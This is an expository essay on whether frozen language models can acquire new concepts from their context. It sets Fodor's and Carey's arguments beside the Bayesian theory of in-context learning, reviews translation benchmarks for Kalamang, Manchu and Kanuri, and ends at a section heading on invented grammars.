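# Can a Frozen Language Model Learn New Concepts from Its Context?

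## What a new concept would be, and what stays fixed in a frozen model

A large language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text, and it writes answers, translations or code by picking one token after another. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that developers adjust during training until the model predicts a very large body of text well. Developers normally stop adjusting the weights before the public uses the model. The model is then frozen, meaning that nothing a user types changes its weights.

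What does vary is the context, the text in front of the model at the time of use. A context may hold instructions, a whole book, worked examples and the model's own earlier output. The model works through it in layers, and at each layer it computes for every token a list of numbers, the token's hidden representation. That list depends on the surrounding tokens as well as on the weights, so "bank" gets one list in a sentence about rivers and a different one in a sentence about mortgages. With W for the weights and c for the context, the model computes

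p_W(next token | c)

Adding a document changes the context c, which changes the hidden representations and the predictions. The weights W keep their values from training. In a new conversation without the document, its effect is gone.

In-context learning is a change in what a model can do that comes from its context, with no change to its weights. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) traces the first large-scale demonstration to OpenAI's GPT-3, which performed new tasks from a prompt alone. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. After a prompt stating that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability as the next word after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 was not trained on that exercise, but it had already learned the concept of nationality and the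 fact about Curie, so the two examples only had to indicate which of its abilities to use. The question is whether a context can also give a frozen model a concept that training did not.

### Four things a reader can gain

Some texts add only a new fact, using concepts the reader already has. For example, a reader can learn from a notice that the library now closes at six on Fridays without needing any new concept.

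A definable concept is new to the learner, but the learner can express it using familiar concepts. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) gives the example of fierljeppen, a Dutch sport in which players jump onto a pole standing in a canal and try to land as far across as possible. Anyone who knows about canals, poles and jumping gets a rough concept of fierljeppen from this description.

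A primitive concept can't be defined in terms of anything the learner already has. The usual example, which goes back to David Hume, is colour for a person blind from birth. Wu (2026) returns to it in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*. On Hume's view, someone who gains sight at thirty and sees red for the first time gets something that no description in terms of shape or sound would have supplied. Fodor, discussed below, thought that most ordinary words express primitive concepts.

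Then there is concept revision, where the learner keeps the word and changes the part it plays in reasoning. Young children will often insist that a single grain of rice weighs nothing, since weight for them is roughly how heavy a thing feels. The psychologist Susan Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, describes lessons that bring such children up against the fact that fifty grains do register on a scale. A child who gives in has done more than correct one measurement. Weight has become something that every bit of matter must have, however small, and it has come apart from density. (A goal stated in the old terms may then stop making sense, which is what writers on AI call an ontological crisis.)

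Learners differ in whether they can define a given concept using concepts they already have. A chemist can define gold as the element with atomic number 79, but a four-year-old learning the word "gold" doesn't yet have the concepts "element" and "atomic number".

### Fodor's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that learning cannot add primitive concepts. Suppose an experimenter privately decides that a "dax" is anything small or red, then shows someone a series of objects and calls some of them daxes. The learner guesses rules and checks them against the objects. But to guess "small or red", the learner must already be able to think of smallness, redness and "or", and to combine them. The objects only make the learner more or less confident in each guess. As Rule and Piantadosi put it in statistical terms, evidence shifts probability among the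 hypotheses on a list but cannot add new ones.

If a concept is primitive, only a hypothesis that already contains it can express it. A learner who lacks the concept therefore has no such hypothesis to test, and can't acquire the concept by testing hypotheses. Fodor concluded that learning never increases what a mind can express. Rule and Piantadosi compare this to a programming language, because no program written in Python expands what Python can express.

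*Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005), the transcript of a symposium, includes Fodor's own three-step summary of his argument. Concept learning is forming and testing hypotheses, primitive concepts cannot be learned that way without circularity, and most concepts are primitive. It follows that people learn hardly any of their concepts, not even "carburetor". Most critics disputed the third step, but Fodor said at the symposium that the argument didn't need it, because even a definable concept like "bachelor" raises the same problem. To learn it by testing hypotheses, a person must entertain the thought that a bachelor is an unmarried man, and anyone who can think about unmarried men already has the concept. Fodor did allow that people might acquire concepts in some way other than learning, as a duckling acquires its attachment to its mother.

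This later version is too strong to be useful here, since it implies that the fierljeppen reader gained nothing. The 1975 version is harder to dismiss, and a frozen model seems to be the clearest case of it, because training has already fixed the model's response to every context it could receive. In 1950 Alan Turing discussed a similar worry about how a machine could learn if its rules of operation cannot change, and he thought the paradox was only apparent. A pocket computer's circuits are also fixed, yet it can run programs its makers never imagined.

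### Carey's reply

In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), Carey argues that people can learn a symbol before they have the concept it stands for, then use the symbol to build the concept. She calls this Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, and her main example is counting.

American middle-class children can recite "one, two, three, four" soon after their second birthday, but Carey reports that at first the words have only an order, like "a, b, c, d". The child then works out that "one" applies to single things, learns "two" seven to nine months later, and then learns "three" and "four". This requires only abilities that infants have been shown to have, such as holding a very small set in mind and matching it item by item against another. Next the child notices that these four words are also the first four in the memorised list, and that each step along the list goes with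 one more thing in the set. The child then concludes that any numeral refers to a set one larger than the numeral before it does. The whole process takes a year and a half to two years from when the child first learns to recite the list. "Seven" now has an exact meaning that no infant ability could have defined, since an infant's approximate sense of quantity cannot distinguish ten things from eleven.

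The recited list served as a placeholder structure, a set of symbols whose only meaning was their relations to one another. Adults use such structures too. Kepler coined *vis motrix* for whatever in the sun moved the planets, and filled in the idea over years by analogy with light and magnetism. According to *The effects of testing the relationships among relational concepts*, statistics students can probably learn that "alpha" and "critical value" move in opposite directions before they know what either is. Text is full of such relations, so Carey's proposal bears directly on a learner that has only text to learn from.

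Carey's later reply to critics, *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014), lays out Fodor's premises and denies two of them. The first is that all learning consists of confirming hypotheses. But people memorise phone numbers, and animals that fall ill after eating an unfamiliar food learn to avoid it, without choosing among candidate explanations. The second is that every new concept must be a logical construction out of old ones, but the concept "seven" is not. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, agree with her about new primitives and add that bootstrapping is only one way to acquire them.

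The philosopher Georges Rey objected that bootstrapping gives a child no new concepts. He argued that the child possessed the number concepts from the start, in the sense of having the potential to use them, and that the counting game only made them manifest. Carey answers that in this sense everyone possesses from birth every concept they will ever use, so the word "possess" no longer distinguishes anything. Rule and Piantadosi locate the remaining difficulty in the analogy between list and sets, because Carey does not specify which analogies a child can consider. If that range is fixed in advance, Fodor's old question applies to it.

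Carey's sense of having a concept is the one to use for a frozen model, because an experimenter can test it by comparing what the model can do with and without the text in its context. Under Rey's sense, whether the model has the concept does not depend on the result of that comparison.

### The same problem in the mathematics of in-context learning

Researchers on language models came upon a close relative of Fodor's argument, mostly without mentioning him. Xie and colleagues start from a simplified picture of training data. Each document has a hidden "concept" behind it, which here means something like a type of document with its typical order of contents; a short biography, say, runs from name to nationality to occupation. (This is a much thinner notion than Fodor's or Carey's.) The concept comes from a fixed family with fixed starting probabilities, the prior. To predict such documents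 well a model must work out which concept it is looking at, and at the time of use it does the same with a prompt:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The model averages the predictions of all its concepts, weighting each concept by its probability given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, this probability, p(concept | prompt), is proportional to p(prompt | concept) · p(concept). As the prompt gains examples, the weights on wrong concepts shrink towards zero and the weight on the right one approaches one. Xie and colleagues proved this for a family of simple text generators, assuming that the right concept belongs to the family and differs enough from the others, and that the prior covers the whole family.

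*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the usual term, "amortized" inference: training does the heavy computation once, and afterwards the model's ordinary computation approximates the answer Bayes' rule would give. This account does not assume that the network stores a table of priors.

Suppose the assumption about the prior fails. A learner has three rules for turning one number into another: double it, add two, or square it. To allow for slips, each rule produces its own answer with probability 0.9 and each of ten wrong answers with probability 0.01. The prior is 0.6 for doubling, 0.4 for adding two, and 0 for squaring. The learner sees the examples 2→4, 3→9, 4→16 and 5→25 one at a time.

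The pair 2→4 fits all three rules and changes nothing. The pair 3→9 fits only squaring. Prior times likelihood gives 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for doubling, 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 for adding two, and 0 × 0.9 = 0 for squaring. Divide by the total, 0.01, and the probabilities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, exactly where they started. A thousand more squares would leave them there. Now shift a thousandth of the prior from adding two to squaring:

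| Prior on squaring | After 2→4 | After 3→9 | After 4→16 | After 5→25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.083 | 0.890 | 0.999 |

A model can quickly learn a task that has a tiny prior probability, but it can never learn one whose prior is zero. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) state the general result that a task with zero probability in training keeps zero probability for every prompt and any number of examples.

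### What composition buys

Squaring was out of reach only because the handwritten list of rules omitted it. A learner that can multiply, and can use the same number twice, can build squaring as TIMES(x, x). Rule and Piantadosi give a similar example from a 1996 model of how children learn words, which builds "x lifts y" from a few basic concepts as CAUSE(x, GO(y, UP)). Everything a learner can build in this way from its basic concepts is their compositional closure. If the prior falls as the formula gets longer, as it usually does in such models, it gets very small but never reaches zero. So every definable concept has some prior probability, and the zero-prior trap applies only to primitive concepts the learner lacks.

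An ideal reasoner also needs little evidence to overcome a small prior. In the example above, each telling pair multiplies the odds on squaring by 90. Even if its prior had been one in a trillion, seven such pairs would have made it the most probable. The hard part for any real learner is finding the right formula among the astronomically many of the same length and keeping all of it in mind.

Rule and Piantadosi take the reply much further. Many simple sets of operations are Turing-universal, meaning that their combinations can carry out any computation. If concepts are computations and a mind has a universal set of operations, then with unlimited time and memory it could build every concept from those operations. Learning would then add no expressive power, but it does when memory is limited. For example, a mind that can hold only five symbols at once cannot directly form a concept six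 symbols long. It can form the concept by packing three of the symbols into one named chunk and the other three into another, then joining the two names. A definition in a document could help a model in the same way, by giving a long construction a short name that later sentences reuse.

There is some evidence that language models do compose in context. Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, replaced Xie and colleagues' unstructured collection of concepts with operations that recombine, as they do in natural language. Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, tested this idea on Meta's LLaMA2 by having it classify customer reviews, film reviews and news topics. In one version they replaced only the usual answers with altered strings, which made a task that almost certainly never occurred in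 training. With enough examples, the largest model scored above 80%, close to its normal performance. In another version they kept the answers and systematically altered the texts. The model then did no better than chance with any number of examples, while a simple statistical classifier learned a little from the same data, scoring about 50% against 41% for guessing.

The model could judge a review and then swap the label, which combines two familiar steps. When the text was altered so that the model could not use its existing abilities, it had no method of learning from scratch. LLaMA2 dates from 2023 and models have improved a great deal since, so the second result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

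Tong and colleagues get around their own zero-prior result in the same way. A model that cannot select an unfamiliar task whole can still carry it out as a series of familiar ones. They trained a small Llama model on six-digit addition and tested it on seven-digit addition. A plan made only of steps the model had practised worked well, but the model did worse with a plan that included seven-digit additions than with no plan. The researchers supplied the plan in both cases, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can find one, which is most of what a learner facing a new concept has to do.

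### How well the Bayesian account fits real models

On the whole, language models do not follow Bayes' rule closely when they update on their context. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this with sequences such as coin flips. They compared a model's prediction of the next flip with its average prediction after it had first invented some further flips, taken over many inventions. Invented flips carry no information, so a Bayesian's average prediction would not change. In longer runs, the predictions of models including Llama2 and GPT-4 drifted. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, found updates that resemble Bayesian ones except that older evidence steadily loses weight. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026) still reported that language models generally violate Bayes'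 rule when they update in context, although they can make complex updates with suitable tools.

Careless updating does not add hypotheses, however, so these results do little to resolve Fodor's problem. A more relevant departure from Bayesian updating appeared in small models trained on regression, the fitting of a formula to data points. Raventós and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of different tasks in training while holding the total amount of training constant. Up to about 64 tasks, the model behaved like a Bayesian whose prior contained exactly those tasks, and it failed on new ones. Past a threshold of roughly 2,900 tasks, it stopped matching that ideal and solved tasks it had not been trained on. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) suggests that this happens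 because training favors simple solutions as well as accurate ones, and one general method is simpler than thousands of stored tasks.

So the zero-prior result applies to an ideal reasoner whose hypotheses are exactly its training tasks, and a model with varied training is not such a reasoner. Little more follows from this, because the new tasks were still regressions. The model generalised from a list of problems to a method for one familiar type of problem. *Learning to Learn a Language* goes further, with a network that trained only on artificial sequences but still picked up structure in natural language from its context. Even there, the designers gave the artificial sequences the statistical character of text.

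### Four checks on a claim that a model learned a concept

Finding out whether a particular model learned a particular concept from a particular text requires experiments, which can mislead in several ways.

Contamination is the presence of the tested material, or something close to it, in the training data. A model that explains fierljeppen after reading a paragraph about it may only be reproducing what it learned in training, since the sport has been written about before. In Bayesian terms, contamination gives the right hypothesis a fairly high prior. Experimenters try to avoid it by inventing their material, training only on text from before a certain date, or choosing something obscure, such as Kalamang, a language with hardly any presence online.

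A context often contains both rules and examples, and a model can answer correctly by copying the pattern of the examples without learning anything from the rules. The examples may also fit more than one rule. Tong and colleagues point out that Japan→Tokyo and France→Paris fit both "capital" and "largest city", and only an example like the USA separates them. When they asked Alibaba's Qwen3-235B to name a sport for each country, accuracy was 60% after eight examples that fit only one rule and 20% after eight that fit several. Removing the rules, then the examples, and measuring how much accuracy drops each time shows which the model relied on.

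Transfer means using the concept in ways the text never demonstrated. Carey relies on transfer in her work with children. Children who have grasped how counting works can produce a set of a given size, estimate, and name the number that results from adding one, while those who have not fail at all three. Fodor complained at the 2005 symposium that psychologists confuse having a concept with being able to sort things by it, when sorting is just one sign among many. Likewise, passing one kind of test on a new concept is only one sign that a model has it.

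Finally, a learner with a new concept should resist falling back on old ones. Teaching does not always replace an old concept. Carey notes that pupils first absorb lessons on fractions into their idea of counting numbers, and that half of the college-bound students who take the American SAT exam do not understand fractions and decimals. A test can detect this only if it includes questions whose answers differ under the old and new concepts. Tong and colleagues built a simple test of this kind by writing × in examples where the answers were sums. Qwen3's predictions stabilized as the number of examples rose to fifty. When each example instead used a symbol drawn from ×, / and −, the predictions did not stabilize and still jumped sharply even with many examples.

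## Translating Kalamang from a single grammar book

Kalamang is a Papuan language of eastern Indonesia. About 130 people speak it, in two villages on the largest of the Karas Islands, off the coast of western New Guinea. Eline Visser's *A grammar of Kalamang* (2020) is the first comprehensive description of the language, based on eleven months of fieldwork and more than fifteen hours of recorded speech.

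Such a small community puts very little text on the web, where most training data comes from. Kalamang also has no close relative with many speakers, as NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT* points out, so a model can't rely on a better-known related language, the way a reader of Spanish can guess at Portuguese. If a frozen model translates Kalamang well with a grammar in its context and badly without one, the grammar is probably the reason.

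In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2024) turned Visser's grammar into a benchmark with fixed questions and scoring. Visser was one of the colleagues, and the Kalamang community gave its permission. Most researchers call the benchmark MTOB, for Machine Translation from One Book. The model translates fifty short sentences in each direction between English and Kalamang. Its context contains text from the grammar, a bilingual word list and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations.

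Most models in 2023 could not fit the whole grammar in their context, so the researchers also prepared shorter versions. *Cartridges* (2025), a later paper that uses the benchmark, describes them. The version with about 50,000 tokens has an overview chapter, the word list and a table of morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. The version with about 100,000 tokens has the chapters that seemed most important for translation.

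### How chrF scores a translation

With so few speakers to judge the results, the researchers scored them automatically with chrF, which compares a translation with a single reference translation by counting the short strings of letters they share. Take every string of one letter in each text, then every string of two letters, and so on up to six, leaving out the spaces. Precision, p, is the share of the model's strings that also occur in the reference. Recall, r, is the share of the reference's strings that also occur in the model's text. The usual version averages each over the six lengths and combines them, giving recall more weight:

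chrF = 100 × 5pr / (4p + r)

Suppose the reference is "dogs eat fish" and the model writes "dogs eat dish".

| String length | Strings in each text | Shared | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |

The two texts have the same length, so precision and recall are equal, and the score is their average, 61, even though the translation is nonsense. A good translation in different words can score much lower. Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, give the example of "From this point forward, wild animals are abundant", which scored 24 against the reference "From there onwards beasts were plentiful".

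Averages over many sentences are more informative than single scores, but even an excellent translator would score well below 100, because the reference is only one of many good translations. A variant called chrF++ also counts matching words and word pairs, which makes it more sensitive to word order. With an invented language, an experimenter can require an exact match instead, as in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026).

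### Did Gemini beat the human?

Anthropic's Claude 2 had the best of the first results, with the word list, the sentence pairs and the 100,000-token version of the grammar in its context. It scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang.

For comparison, Garrett Tanzer, the lead researcher, learned Kalamang from the same materials and took the test. According to NLP News, Tanzer read the grammar for more than ten hours and then spent several weeks translating, looking things up in the sentence pairs and on the internet. Tanzer scored 51.6 translating into English and 57.0 into Kalamang. These are a diligent beginner's scores, and a native speaker would presumably do much better.

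In early 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could fit the entire grammar in its context. Accounts differ on whether it beat Tanzer. Google said the model translated into Kalamang "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content", as quoted in Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation*. NLP News called the result close to human level. In *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025) call it better than human, citing Google's score of 59.1. They got 59.0 when they repeated the test.

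Gemini scored about two points higher than Tanzer when translating into Kalamang, but on fifty sentences that isn't a real lead. Shaw and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of about three points in their own Kalamang scores for a comparable model. Google's description of Gemini and the human learner as performing at a similar level therefore seems right. Google also collected human ratings of the translations, but Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2025) object in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* that the rater was the same non-fluent learner whose translations were being compared with Gemini's.

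Later models got into the same range without clearly passing it. *MiniMax-01* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company MiniMax, compares several models with and without the book. Shaw and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and Meta's *Llama 4* page gives scores for Llama 4 Maverick. These are the chrF scores for translation into Kalamang:

| Model | Tested by | No help | Whole book |
|---|---|---|---|
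| Gemini 1.5 Pro (later version) | *MiniMax-01* | 16.8 | 57.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | *MiniMax-01* | 20.2 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | *MiniMax-01* | 12.2 | 53.3 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | *MiniMax-01* | 6.0 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | Shaw and colleagues | 17.4 | 58.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | not given | 50.8 |

Maverick did better with half the book, scoring 54.0. It scored 46.7 translating into English with the whole book, two points above Claude 2 and five below Tanzer. MiniMax measured that direction with BLEURT, a trained metric of closeness in meaning, so the 63.1 it reported for Gemini 1.5 Pro can't be compared with Tanzer's chrF score.

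These models are all from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better. But the benchmark may have lost some of its value, because newer models may have seen the grammar in training. Visser's thesis is free to download, and the revised book, *A grammar of Kalamang* (Visser, 2022), has an open licence and its source files are on GitHub. Developers commonly collect training data from sites like these. *SIEVE* (2026), which still used the benchmark, does not print sample questions, to keep them from leaking.

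MiniMax's engineers searched their own training data and found very little about Kalamang. Their model had the lowest score without the material in its context, and they suspect that the rival models had trained on relevant Kalamang data. That is plausible, but scores in the teens are weak evidence for it, because some strings of letters match by chance and Kalamang has borrowed words from the language family that includes Indonesian, which the models know. Adding the material to the context raised scores by at least 35 points for every model in the table with both scores. Earlier exposure could have made the material easier to use, but it can hardly explain most of that gain.

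### What in the book helps

The gain could come from the book's explanations or only from its translated example sentences. Aycock and colleagues separated the two by hand. The example sentences, along with translated words and phrases, came to about 18,000 words, and the explanations to about 81,000. They put different parts in the context of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than 1.5 Pro, and scored its translations with chrF++ on all 100 test sentences in each translation direction.

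| In the context | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five similar sentences for each word | 38.9 | 33.4 |

These scores are lower than the earlier ones partly because the model is weaker and partly because the table leaves out the benchmark's own sentence pairs. When those pairs and the word list were added to the whole book, the scores were 43.7 and 46.1.

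The examples alone did as well as the whole book for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher, but Aycock and colleagues think this comes from its extra vocabulary. Across all the prompts they tried, they could predict the score well from the percentage of the test's distinct words that appeared in the prompt. Each additional ten percentage points went with a score about 3.7 points higher into Kalamang and 3.1 points higher into English. The explanations quote many Kalamang words, which may be why they helped when the model had nothing else. A few sentences chosen for their resemblance to the test sentence, about 800 words in all, scored higher for translation into Kalamang than the whole book of nearly 100,000 words (last row of the table).

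Grammatical information in the examples may also help, which complicates the conclusion that only examples matter. Linguists usually write a gloss under each example, a line that gives the meaning or grammatical job of every part of every word. When translating into Kalamang, the model scored 33.7 with neatly formatted examples and their glosses, within a point of its score with the whole book. It scored 26.6 with the same sentences without glosses. Some of that seven-point gain must come from using the glosses as a dictionary, but the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of their grammatical information. Glosses made no difference when translating into English.

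Aycock and colleagues also trained NLLB, a small model made only for translation, further on the book's 1,239 example sentences, which took an hour on a single graphics processor. NLLB then scored 34.2 into Kalamang, matching Gemini with the whole book in its context, but only 28.6 into English. Further training isn't in-context learning, but NLLB matched Gemini into Kalamang without seeing any of the book's explanations, so Gemini's score there isn't evidence that it understood them.

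The researchers also tried grammars of Nepali and Guarani, a language of Paraguay, because Gemini could already translate both to some extent. The Nepali book made almost no difference. The Guarani book's explanations alone lowered the score from 26.6 to 19.3 for translation into Guarani and from 41.3 to 34.5 for translation out of it. Its examples alone changed each score by no more than a point.

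Grammar did help a little with tasks about grammar. In one, Gemini had to pick the real Kalamang sentence from a pair in which the other had the same words in a different order, so guessing would score 50%. When the researchers shuffled all the words, Gemini scored 54% with no help, 62% with the explanations, 76% with the whole book and 80% with the examples. It did best, at 83%, with the examples plus a list of general facts about the language from a database that linguists maintain. These include that Kalamang has no definite article, puts subjects before verbs and repeats nouns for grammatical purposes. When the researchers swapped only two neighbouring words, the best score was 65%. Gemini scored at least 99% on the same tests in English.

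In the other task Gemini wrote the glosses itself. It got 46.1% of word parts correct with the examples plus the list of facts, 45.4% with the examples alone, 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0% with the explanations alone. The 0.7-point gain from adding the list of facts and the three-point gain in the previous task are both small for tests of this size, so the evidence that the model learned from stated grammar is weak even here.

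Other teams have since found much the same. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reviews a follow-up by Jonathan Hus and Antonios Anastasopoulos, who tried grammar books for sixteen languages. Shaw and colleagues note that in all but three cases, the model did better with only the dictionary and example sentences than when it was also given the full book. In a partial exception, *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) measured some learning from explanations in languages they constructed from Latin and French, though it shrank as the grammar got more complex. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) reports on training a model to use this kind of material better.

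### Manchu with the letters changed

Perhaps the model can't find the right rule in a long book. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) cites work that identifies this as a bottleneck. The Manchu study by Pei and colleagues is a useful check because the researchers found the relevant rules for the model. Manchu, an official language of China's Qing dynasty, now has very few speakers but good dictionaries and grammars. For each of 337 test sentences, the researchers identified the grammatical features it contained and gave OpenAI's GPT-4o only the passages about those features.

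They added one kind of help at a time and measured translation into English with chrF:

| Help added | chrF |
|---|---|
| None | 21.9 |
| Dictionary entries for the words in the sentence | 31.8 |
| Meanings of the suffixes, and common phrases | 32.7 |
| Ten similar example sentences | 33.7 |
| Grammar passages, with their own examples | 33.8 |
| Instructions to analyse the grammar step by step | 33.4 |

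Nearly all the gain came from the dictionary. The grammar passages added almost nothing, and the instructions to work step by step made things slightly worse, because the model made mistakes in its analysis and carried them into the translation. (Models have become much better at working through problems in steps since GPT-4o, so that last result may not hold today.)

The order of the steps favours this conclusion somewhat, because Manchu expresses much of its grammar with suffixes and the model already had an explanation of every suffix in the sentence before it saw any grammar passage. The grammar book therefore seems to have added little to a dictionary that already included some grammar. The study also covers only translation into English, where a model can do a lot with word meanings alone. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) makes the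 general point that a model that knows the target language well can build a sensible sentence from the meanings of the source words. Given "wolf", "sheep" and "eat", for example, most readers would guess without a grammar that the wolf ate the sheep.

To find out how much the models had already learned about Manchu in training, Pei and colleagues disguised it. In the test sentences, the dictionary and the examples, they replaced each Manchu vowel with the next vowel and each consonant with the next consonant, so *amban* became *encep*. They left the English unchanged. No model can have seen this disguised language before. All the models scored a little lower on it, so they were mostly working from what was in their context. The drop was largest for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that may have trained on more Manchu than the others.

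### Native speakers judge Kanuri

All of these scores depend on counting letters, and none of the researchers who split up the Kalamang book could speak Kalamang. Shaw and colleagues instead chose Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers, mainly in northeastern Nigeria, but little text online. They scanned a 373-page grammar from 1981, which nobody had digitised before, and extracted 2,001 example sentences. GPT-4.1 then translated English sentences into Kanuri using a dictionary and either the whole grammar or only its examples. About a hundred of the sentences covered general subjects, and another hundred covered health and humanitarian aid. A linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri also translated the general ones, using the dictionary and the grammar.

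To judge fluency, native speakers saw two Kanuri sentences without the English original and chose the more natural. One was by a native translator and the other by the model or the linguist. To judge accuracy, other native speakers translated both back into English, and an English speaker chose the one closer in meaning to the original. A score of 100 would mean that the judges chose the model's version as often as the native translator's. For the general sentences the results were:

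| Translator | chrF | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the whole grammar | 17.7 | 8.7 | 21.2 |
| GPT-4.1 with only the examples | 19.2 | 15.4 | 28.9 |
| Linguist with the whole grammar | 19.3 | 11.5 | 26.9 |

A fluency score of 15.4 means that judges preferred the model's sentence in about eight comparisons out of a hundred. The judges' scores have standard deviations of four to seven points, so the ranking of the three is uncertain, but all are clearly far behind a native speaker. On the humanitarian sentences, the model's accuracy was 35.3 with either kind of help, and its fluency was below 9.

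One English sentence advised keeping away from a person who is shouting in public. The model translated it into Kanuri, and a native speaker translated the result back as "Whoever constantly investigates where meetings are being held should always be informed." Back-translation adds some errors of its own, and it turned a native translator's "toad" into "salamander", but it didn't lose the whole meaning.

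The same model scored 58 on Kalamang and less than 25 on these Kanuri sentences, partly because the Kalamang test is easy. When Shaw and colleagues used simple sentences from a Kanuri language course, the score rose to between 27 and 33. A near-human score on Kalamang therefore doesn't imply a near-human grasp of the language in general.

The experiments show that grammatical explanations did not help these models translate, but the models may still have understood them. Even the linguist, who worked sentence by sentence through the relevant sections, did no better than the model did with examples alone. Reference grammars are written for linguists who want to know how a language works, and they may be a poor guide to translation for anyone.

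### New labels for old concepts

Even if a model translated Kalamang perfectly from the book, it might not have learned any new concepts. Kalamang speakers call a dog *bal* and a fish *sor*, and a model that reads this in a word list learns new labels for two concepts it already has. Much of translation consists of this relabelling.

Some of the results above suggest how much of the translation can be done by matching words. Aycock and colleagues scored 18.9 into Kalamang by replacing each word with its dictionary entry, without a language model. Gemini scored 29.1 with only a word list and 34.4 with the whole book. The disguised Manchu is the clearest case. Changing every letter gives each word a new label but leaves the rest of the language as it was, and most models' scores barely changed. Tanzer and colleagues also describe a sentence for which the retrieved words were largely enough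 to guess the translation. Adding grammar made the result more faithful but more awkward.

Some Kalamang words have no single English word that matches them exactly. The verb *na* means "eat or drink", and the pronoun *ma* covers "he", "she" and "it". These concepts are easy to define, but translating them correctly can lower a model's score. Aycock and colleagues show a translation in which Gemini wrote "He/She", in the style of the grammar book, and lost points because the reference translation did not.

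A harder case is the small word *se*. It appears twice in an example that Aycock and colleagues take from Visser's grammar, which begins like this:

| bal | se | sor=at | na |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | iamitive | fish + object marker | consume |

The English translation is "The dog ate the fish". English marks the object by putting it after the verb, while Kalamang puts the verb last and attaches *at* to the object. That is a new rule, but it uses the familiar concept of an object. Nothing in the English corresponds to *se*, which linguists call an iamitive, from the Latin *iam*, "already". Roughly, an iamitive indicates that a situation has come about and that things are now different from before. "Already" is the nearest English word, but it often suggests that something happened sooner than expected. An iamitive need not, so speakers of languages that have one can use it for fruit that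 has ripened at the normal time.

The benchmark can't show whether a model has learned this. When the model translates into English, it can ignore *se*, as the published translation does. When it translates into Kalamang, the English sentence gives little or no indication of whether a Kalamang speaker would use *se*. If the model leaves the word out and writes *bal sorat na*, it scores 62, almost the same as "dogs eat dish" in the earlier example. An average score therefore doesn't distinguish a model that lacks the category from one that confuses two nouns.

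In another test, Gemini chose between a real sentence and a copy with two neighbouring words swapped. This comes closer to testing whether a model has learned *se*, because it penalises a model that misplaces the word. Gemini chose correctly 62% of the time with the whole book in its context and 56% with nothing in its context. But a model could learn where *se* goes without learning what it means.

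A proper test would describe short scenes and ask the model whether a Kalamang speaker would use *se* in each. The test would need some scenes where treating *se* as "already" gives the wrong answer, such as one where fruit ripens exactly when everyone expected. Kalamang speakers would need to supply the right answers, and there are only about 130 of them.

Even a model that passed might not have learned a new concept. Indonesian has a very common word, *sudah*, that works much like *se*, and all the large models have trained on a great deal of Indonesian. Linguists have also written in English about such words, which they call iamitives. For these models *se* is at most a definable concept, and it may be little more than a new label for *sudah*. Much of Kalamang is unfamiliar to English speakers, but a model's training data can cover hundreds of languages and linguists' descriptions of many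 more, so it will probably include most of Kalamang's categories. To be sure that a rule is new to a model, an experimenter would probably have to invent it.

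## Whether models can apply grammar rules they are given

A grammar invented after a model's training has ended cannot appear in its training text. Jackson Petty, Jaulie Goe and Tal Linzen of New York University took this approach in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (April 2026). They gave each model a complete grammar for a pair of invented languages and one sentence to translate. The prompt contained no example translations, the most useful part of the Kalamang book, so a model could succeed only by using the rules.

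### Two languages from one grammar

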